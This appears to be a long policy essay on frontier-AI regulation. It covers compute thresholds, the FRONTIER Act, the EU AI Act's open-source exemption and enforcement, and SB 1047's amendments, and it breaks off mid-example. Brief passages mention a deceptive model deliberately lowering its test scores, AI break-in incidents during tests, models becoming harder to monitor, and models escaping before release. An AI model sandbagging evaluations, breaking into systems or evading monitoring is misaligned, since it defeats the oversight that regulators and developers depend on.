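The disputes over which companies are covered and what happens to them both broke out in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks asked whether 10^25 was "still the Frontier" and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the outside evaluators would not need a licence (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Raising the threshold would have addressed Sacks's objection but not the safety advocates' concerns.

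Sacks had a point about the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much computation about every two years, so their $7 million training run would cost about $3 million by late 2026. But the framework Anthropic (2026) had published in June combined that threshold with tests of revenue and spending. A bill that kept those tests would leave out most start-ups, however cheap training became.

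### Who may change the number

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, which it can do without proposing a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to any change.

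The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the act's compute threshold at least every two years, and would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The review would have to take better algorithms into account, although they are the main reason to lower a threshold, since they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If a dangerous model appeared below the 10^26 threshold, only Congress could extend the act to cover it.

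That rule protects small companies from an agency that might gradually extend its reach, but it also means the law can adapt if risk falls and not if it rises. Biden's order had let the Secretary of Commerce move the threshold either way. Anthropic's framework calls for an agency to review the criteria every year, with safeguards against excessive discretion, and accepts that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do. When legislators decide who may change the threshold, and in which direction, they are again taking a position on how large the danger may become.

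### Better algorithms, copied models and longer thinking

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. At the slow rate, developers could reproduce it with 10^25 after about two years, and at the fast rate after about seven months. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability would have to fall just as quickly, until it covered many small developers. No such threshold would work if progress eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

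The largest training runs have meanwhile been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a frontier run of 10^25 operations in 2023 would grow to 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026, and a new model at the European threshold would then use less than 2% of the frontier's computation. Regulators would therefore have to raise the threshold to follow the frontier but lower it to follow a fixed ability, and they could defend either change as keeping the law up to date.

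Hooker's evidence for better algorithms and data includes small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many weights. The comparison exaggerates the problem for these laws, because their thresholds are measured in operations and Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the same rule of thumb, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama on 15 trillion took about 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon used only about five times as much computation. That is still a large reduction in less than a year, but it is within the range that *The Closing Window* gives.

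Distillation is a more direct way to stay under a threshold, because the smaller model can be nearly as capable as the original while using fewer than 10^25 operations in its own training. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this may not work in Europe, because the EU AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model by its measured abilities. The FRONTIER Act has no such alternative. It counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later changes the developer makes, so a company that distilled a rival's model would not have to count the computation behind the rival model's answers.

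Computation spent after training is harder still to fit into a threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their results improve with more time. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. He doubts, though, that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

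Legislators can't fix this by adding the computation spent in use to the training total. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B that wrote ten million tokens of reasoning about one problem would use about 8 × 10^18 operations. That is less than a millionth of its training total, yet it might determine whether the model solves the problem. The amount also depends on the user, so the developer cannot know it when deciding whether the law applies. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law imposes a duty based on computation spent in use.

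Even what counts toward the training total is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and developers repeat it often. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on later training, its model is below 10^26 by Heim and Koessler's method but above it under the FRONTIER Act. Hooker warned that loose definitions would invite companies to exploit such differences. Developers have since put much more computation into training after the main run, which makes counting only the main run harder to defend.

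### How many models cross each threshold

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25. Outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. In *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), Tech Jack Solutions cited Epoch AI data showing more than 30 models above the threshold, but it gave a count of 12 shortly before and shortly after, so the figure is rough. Counts of models above 10^26 are no more reliable, because leading developers rarely publish how much computation they used for training and outsiders have to infer it.

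*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median estimates of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 81 with more than 10^26 by the end of 2028. Few of those models would be at the frontier by then. A regulator with a fixed budget would have less time for each model, and a threshold that legislators accepted because it affected only a handful of companies would affect more of them.

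### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that almost every model in use in 2024, including some that already did harm, fell below the existing thresholds. She thinks governments that concentrate on future models should say which dangers they have in mind. She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures.

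Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They call computation "a very crude proxy for risk", because it is only loosely connected to how well a model predicts text, as prediction is to the model's abilities, and those abilities to the harm people suffer. They argue that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. American environmental officials use thresholds this way, carrying out a full assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. A model above the threshold would be subject to reporting and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing 10^25 operations.

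This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a mistake only leads to some unnecessary testing. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would examine. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin and regular updates, but the FRONTIER Act does not allow the updates that would help.

The best defence on this point is that thresholds give early warning. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. If that remains true, a threshold near the frontier lets officials see a new ability early, but it cannot stop the ability from later spreading to smaller models. That is enough for someone who wants disclosure, but not for someone who thinks the first few copies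 in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe.

Hooker's moving threshold, set at a percentile, would always cover some models, even in a year when all of them were harmless. A developer also could not know before training where the threshold would fall, because it would depend on the year's other models. Her risk index could be more accurate, but experts would have to agree on how much weight to give each danger. Compute thresholds had appealed to lawmakers partly because they avoided that question.

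Ball also objects, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a threshold gives developers another reason to economise on computation. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts computation without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Both can be right, depending on how far a developer is above the threshold. A company just above 10^26 might trim its run slightly to escape the law, while one at ten times that level would have to give up most of its advantage or find a much better method, which it already had strong commercial reasons to look for.

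### Testing abilities instead

A law could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ability is more closely tied to the danger than computation is, but testers find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the test results. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats the two measures as complements and reserves computation for the first selection of models because it is much easier to measure.

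Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 selects models by ability. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), officials would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but cannot work out the answer alone, as it could with a compute threshold. That uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be much harder to defend in a law that imposed fines.

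Companies' own thresholds show how hard it is to word a definition of danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how three leading developers decide that a model is dangerously good at AI research. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating", while Anthropic refers to a doubling of its rate, meaning two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain from more computation and better algorithms, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

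The paper proposes a common trigger, which would be met when progress is at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Applying it would require a benchmark with several years of results on which the best models were not already close to the maximum score. The trigger would also be slow, because 15 months' worth of progress at the trend rate would have happened before anyone could confirm that it had been met.

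### Regulating the company

Anthropic once proposed regulating companies above a certain financial size instead of models above a compute threshold. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* puts the suggested cut-offs at about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Better algorithms do not weaken such a test, and the law can cover everything a company does with AI, including work on models it never releases. Officials can also check audited accounts more easily than the amount of compute used in training.

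But a company's size is a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous. A bank might spend $1 billion a year on harmless AI, and a small laboratory with a better method might build something dangerous on a modest budget. Most of the recent proposals therefore set thresholds for both computation and money. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

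How a bill combines its tests for compute, revenue and spending can matter as much as the thresholds it sets. A laboratory might have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spend $2 billion a year on research, but have nothing to sell yet. The Great American AI Act draft would not cover it, because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report on its models, but not to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit, because those duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests. Anthropic's framework would cover it in full, because meeting either of those two tests is enough.

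## Open-source exemptions and the systemic-risk tier in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts developers from some documentation requirements if they release a smaller model under an open-source licence. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk tier, where this exemption does not apply. Negotiators agreed on these terms in December 2023, weeks after France, Germany and Italy had asked them to drop binding rules for models altogether.

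### How the negotiators arrived at two tiers

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on others, such as software for hiring, credit and policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models. A company that built a hiring tool on GPT-4 would have carried the duties, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

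The member governments agreed in December 2022 that general-purpose AI needed some rules, but left the details for later. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 went much further. It required developers of foundation models (roughly what the final act calls general-purpose models) to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register the models in an EU database. These duties applied to models of every size, whether or not they were open source.

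That autumn Parliament and Spain, which was negotiating for the governments, moved towards applying stricter rules only to the most powerful models. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes a plan for adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) made public on 19 November, they proposed that the law cover AI systems and their uses but not the underlying models. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would instead follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets listing each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. There would be no sanctions at first.

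An earlier proposal would have applied only to the largest providers, most of them American. The Decoder reports that the three governments feared this would make people trust smaller European providers less. Small companies usually ask for exemptions from safety rules, but cautious customers may see an exempt company as less safe.

Verfassungsblog and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attribute the governments' position to pressure from domestic companies. The main companies were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which had published the weights of its first model in September. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the act had begun as a product-safety law and should regulate applications rather than models. IBM had made a similar argument to the US Senate in May.

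Not all defenders of openness sided with Mistral. Open Future, which campaigns for open technology, preferred binding duties that grew with a model's reach, and its *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an act that left out foundation models would be a "historic failure". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December.

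The three governments gave up self-regulation, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them. Parliament agreed to limit its proposed risk-reduction duties to the most capable models and accepted lighter rules for open-source ones. The Commission had to accept rules on models that its own draft had left out, but gained the sole power to enforce them. The Act kept the code of conduct in a weaker role, as a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply.

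Mistral benefited from this. Its September model had 7.3 billion weights, and by the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 228 trillion tokens to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. That is almost 15 times as many tokens as Meta later used for Llama 3.1. Even so, President Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

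### Which duties an open licence removes

These duties apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations, about what developers typically use for a model with a billion weights, and can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which stays outside the rules even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

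| Duty | Open-source model below the systemic-risk tier | Other model below the tier | Any model in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
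| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists several conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not make money from the licence. The developer can keep the training data private, so open source under the act is closer to a freely licensed open-weight model than to open-source software.

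According to the act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, open models receive the exemption because they are transparent. A company that can download a model and read about its architecture needs less special documentation. But published weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright duties remain. Publishing the weights also does not show whether the model can help make a pathogen, and the preamble does not accept openness as a sufficient reason to waive the rules for a model that may pose a systemic risk.

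A model enters the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. Its duties continue while the Commission considers any claim that the model is an exception. Under the guidelines, a developer cannot support such a claim by arguing that safeguards make the model harmless. The guidelines also let the standard for "the most advanced models" change over time, so a model could leave the tier as others overtake it. This reduces the problem of a fixed threshold, though each developer has to make the case for its own model.

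### gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 405B under the act

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties took effect. It reported using 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision:

(2.1 × 10^6) × 3600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

Chips don't sustain their maximum speed, so the true total was probably well below this. The model stays below the systemic-risk tier unless OpenAI used a great deal more computing power to generate synthetic training data, which also counts toward the total. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows everything the exemption requires. OpenAI therefore needed only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for this model. The act did not require the worst-case tests in biology and hacking that OpenAI ran before release.

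The Commission could still put a model like this in the tier by a formal decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of weights and the size of the dataset among the criteria. Another criterion is reach, which the act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That measure suits closed models with customer accounts, but people can download gpt-oss-120b without registering, so the Commission would probably have to rely on what the model can do.

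Llama 3.1 405B falls within the tier, at almost four times the threshold. It would also have failed the open-source test, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, but open-source status makes no difference above the threshold. Meta released the model in July 2024, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By then the model will be three years old, and Meta will have a good argument that it is far from the most advanced.

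If Meta published such a model today, it would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. Tests would be of little use after release, and Meta could then report only the incidents it heard about. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public, so the code of practice ends its security commitment when a developer publishes them. It also waives that commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. Because this waiver is based on marginal risk, each strong open-weight release can reduce the commitments of companies that keep weaker models closed.

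### When a modifier becomes responsible

Other people can modify open-weight models, so the Commission had to decide when those who do so take on a developer's duties. Its guidelines set the threshold at modifications that use one-third of the computation used for the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this applies only to outsiders. When the original developer trains its own model further, the result is still legally the same model.

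Few modifiers will come near that line. One-third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tuned the model on ten billion tokens would use

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22

or about a five-hundredth of what it would take. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the guidelines supply a substitute. For a model in the tier it is one-third of 10^25.

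A modifier that crosses the compute threshold only has to document its own changes if the model is an ordinary one, but takes on all the systemic-risk duties if the model is in the systemic-risk tier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold exempts the thousands of companies that adapt models for uses such as legal advice or customer service. It also exempts anyone who removes a model's refusals, because that takes very little computation. Other laws may still punish what that person does with the model, but under these provisions the original developer has to consider that possibility before publishing the model.

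### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The act leaves the details of good testing and risk reduction to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on its safety provisions. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models in the systemic-risk tier. Those who sign the code agree to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

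A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies already published some of the strongest open-weight models.

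### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's 2026 simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the tiers, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to the classification rule or to Article 53, which contains the open-source exemption.

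On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission can demand information, test models and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can also be fined for giving misleading answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

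The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Developers of open-source models can expect the copyright questions too, because their exemption does not cover copyright duties.

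OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents involving Anthropic's models gave the office a harder case. It found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

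It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the act's reach for this reason. The Commission can cite its own guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and the developer must assess its risks from then on. That argument is stronger for a model the company later sells in Europe than for one it never releases. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. A ruling for the companies would be worst for people who mainly fear that a model will escape before release.

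An open letter to EU leaders in November identified another weakness, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter's supporters included Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, and its signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. Officials can at least run the tests on open-weight models without the developer's help. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU was testing Chinese open-weight models in October as part of its cybersecurity work.

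By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any investigation of an open-weight model or any order against one. A recall would in any case affect only the developer's official copy.

### Catastrophe, industrial policy and the final text

Fear of losing control of AI clearly influenced the systemic-risk tier. The risks named in the preamble include models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase also appears in the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park five weeks before the deal on the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021.

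But the same passage of the preamble also lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects "an entire city". Parliament had wanted rules for models in June 2023 mainly because of more ordinary risks like these. A legislator who dismissed the risk of extinction could therefore still vote for the tier. Worry about catastrophe is probably the main reason the heaviest duties depend on a model's capabilities instead of its uses, and apply only to the most advanced models.

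Industrial policy most affected which companies escaped those duties. The three governments did not eliminate binding rules, but they helped secure a law whose costly testing requirements did not apply to Mistral's 2023 models. The open-source exemption owes less to them, because Parliament's June text had already excused open-source components other than foundation models, and in July 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profits had asked for lighter duties for open developers. The exemption also spares a company only some documentation and the need to appoint a representative, which helps a small developer but is unlikely to determine whether it survives.

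In February 2024, before the act had become law, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, without the weights, so the model could not use the open-source exemption. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of Parliament felt misled, since they had heard so much about protecting an independent European champion of open AI.

The exemption is open to developers from any country. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model with 37 billion active weights that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It published R1 under a licence that permits almost any use. Unless the later training was unusually large, R1 falls below the systemic-risk tier and qualifies for the open-source exemption, so DeepSeek does not need a representative in Europe. European governments had wanted the exemption for their own start-ups, but it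 would also leave the Commission with nobody in Europe to question about one of the best-known Chinese models.

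## SB 1047 and its amendments, version by version

In 2024, California lawmakers faced the question of when someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. The European Commission answered the same question in 2025. The first version of California's bill, SB 1047, set no threshold, and later versions set three different ones.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of the group that had published the extinction statement. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. The last went in September to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it.

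### What the bill first required

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". It defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform about as well, so a company could not avoid the bill by training an equally capable model with less compute.

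The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; or any other threat of similar severity. The bill did not define mass casualties. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but called $500 million "remarkably high" and asked for its removal, partly because testers could hardly estimate in advance how much damage a model might do. The figure stayed in every version.

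Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model could help cause critical harm, or was close to being able to, even after others had modified it. A developer that made the determination certified it to the state under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties.

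A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but it first had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training or, later, release the model. It also had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

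A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would issue safety standards, accredit auditors and charge developers fees. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Courts could also award damages to people harmed and order the company to shut the model down or delete it.

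### The changes of spring and early summer

A coalition of industry groups argued that the safety determination was a catch-22, because a company has to train a model before testing it, but the bill required the company to certify the model safe before training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied in April that the coalition had misread the bill, which let developers train with safeguards if they could not make the determination. The committee thought most developers would be in that position.

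Wiener changed the wording anyway. By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The California Chamber of Commerce still complained of a catch-22. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety plan and assess the model's risks. That ended the catch-22, but it also left the Chamber's members with no way to exempt a harmless model from the bill's duties.

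The shutdown rule worried open-source developers most. The February text required the ability to stop "all copies and derivative models" on all computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. A developer that had published its weights could read this as a duty to switch off copies it could not reach. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener's June amendments excluded models that people had obtained under a licence open to anyone. The Chamber found the new wording hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced it with a rule that covered only modified versions the developer controlled.

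Lawyers for Andreessen Horowitz (2024) then noticed that the committee had limited the rule for modified versions but not for the covered model itself. The final text limits it for both.

By early June, a covered model also had to have cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices. Wiener said he wanted to focus on well-resourced developers. The committee's text also dropped the clause about cheaper models of equal ability. At the optimistic 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute threshold. If prices fell at the rate they cited, the same money would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 operations by 2026. The committee acknowledged that if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

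Other June changes made the bill stricter. The committee closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape most duties by copying its own model to another machine, since the copy counted as a derivative. The amended bill also barred developers, from 2028, from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. A certificate required before release works much like a licence, even if a private auditor issues it, though the committee denied that this was a licensing regime. The final bill instead required yearly audits from 2026 and gave auditors no power to stop a release.

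The committee also rewrote the test for attributing a harm to a model. The February text counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. It replaced the test with a narrower exception for information that was already public.

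### Anthropic's July letter and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the committee made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to letting the state decide which precautions were good enough and fine companies before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had written the industry's first policy on such precautions less than a year earlier, and found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. It thought a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong precautions.

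Anthropic proposed that each developer publish a safety plan of its own choosing. The state would punish companies that had no plan or lied about following it. Otherwise, it could intervene before any harm occurred only if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic expected this to appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could skip precautions they thought pointless "at their own peril".

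SB 1047 was a serious attempt to write a rule for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Its weakness is that other people would share the risk, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the February rules with those in the California Legislature's final text.

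| Subject | Objection | February rule | Final rule | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Investors: the bill would burden start-ups | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Coverage of equally capable models trained more cheaply |
| Copies outside the developer's control | California Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz: nobody can switch off published weights | Be able to shut down all copies and derivatives | Be able to shut down only those the developer controls | A duty that open-weight developers probably could not have met |
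| Fine-tuning | Anthropic: the line should be predictable. Andreessen Horowitz: the rule ignored cost | Original developer responsible, however large the changes | Fine-tuner responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | The original developer's responsibility for heavily modified versions |
| Standard of safety | Andreessen Horowitz: "reasonable assurance" is vague | The plan must give reasonable assurance of safety | The developer must take reasonable care | A duty to show that the plan would probably work |
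| Perjury | Andreessen Horowitz: executives could face charges over judgement calls | Certify safety under penalty of perjury | Sign a statement, subject to existing law on false documents | The threat of a perjury charge |
| Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz: too much discretion | A new division writes safety standards | An existing agency gives guidance and regulates auditors, with a nine-member board | A specialised regulator |
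| Penalties before harm | Anthropic: too early to enforce detailed rules | Fines with or without harm | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat | Fines for a careless company that has been lucky so far |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" matters most when the science is uncertain. If a company uses the best tests available and still cannot tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, its plan gives no reasonable assurance of safety, but the company may well have taken reasonable care. The final bill still forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or using it inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The February version's ban on starting a dangerous training run was gone by June.

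The final version of the bill also still allowed the attorney general to act before harm occurred. The February version allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but set no such condition on fines. The final version reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for injunctions. Calvin notes that California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar.

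Some August changes had little to do with safety. One removed the February bill's requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices and treat customers equally. The rule was one of the bill's few direct checks on concentrated power, and it might have protected a start-up from a cloud provider that favoured its own partners. Anthropic called it unrelated to catastrophe, and Calvin reports that both start-ups and larger companies worried about its side effects.

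### One fine-tuned model under four versions

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model for about $140 million, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. Another company, Birch, trains the model further to design industrial chemicals, using 4 × 10^25 operations, for about $28 million.

Under the February text, Birch's model is only a derivative of Alder's. Alder has to put reasonable safeguards in place against anyone using the derivative to cause critical harm, although it may never see the data that Birch used. The version of 5 June moves responsibility to the fine-tuner once it uses more than 25% of the original computation. Birch has used

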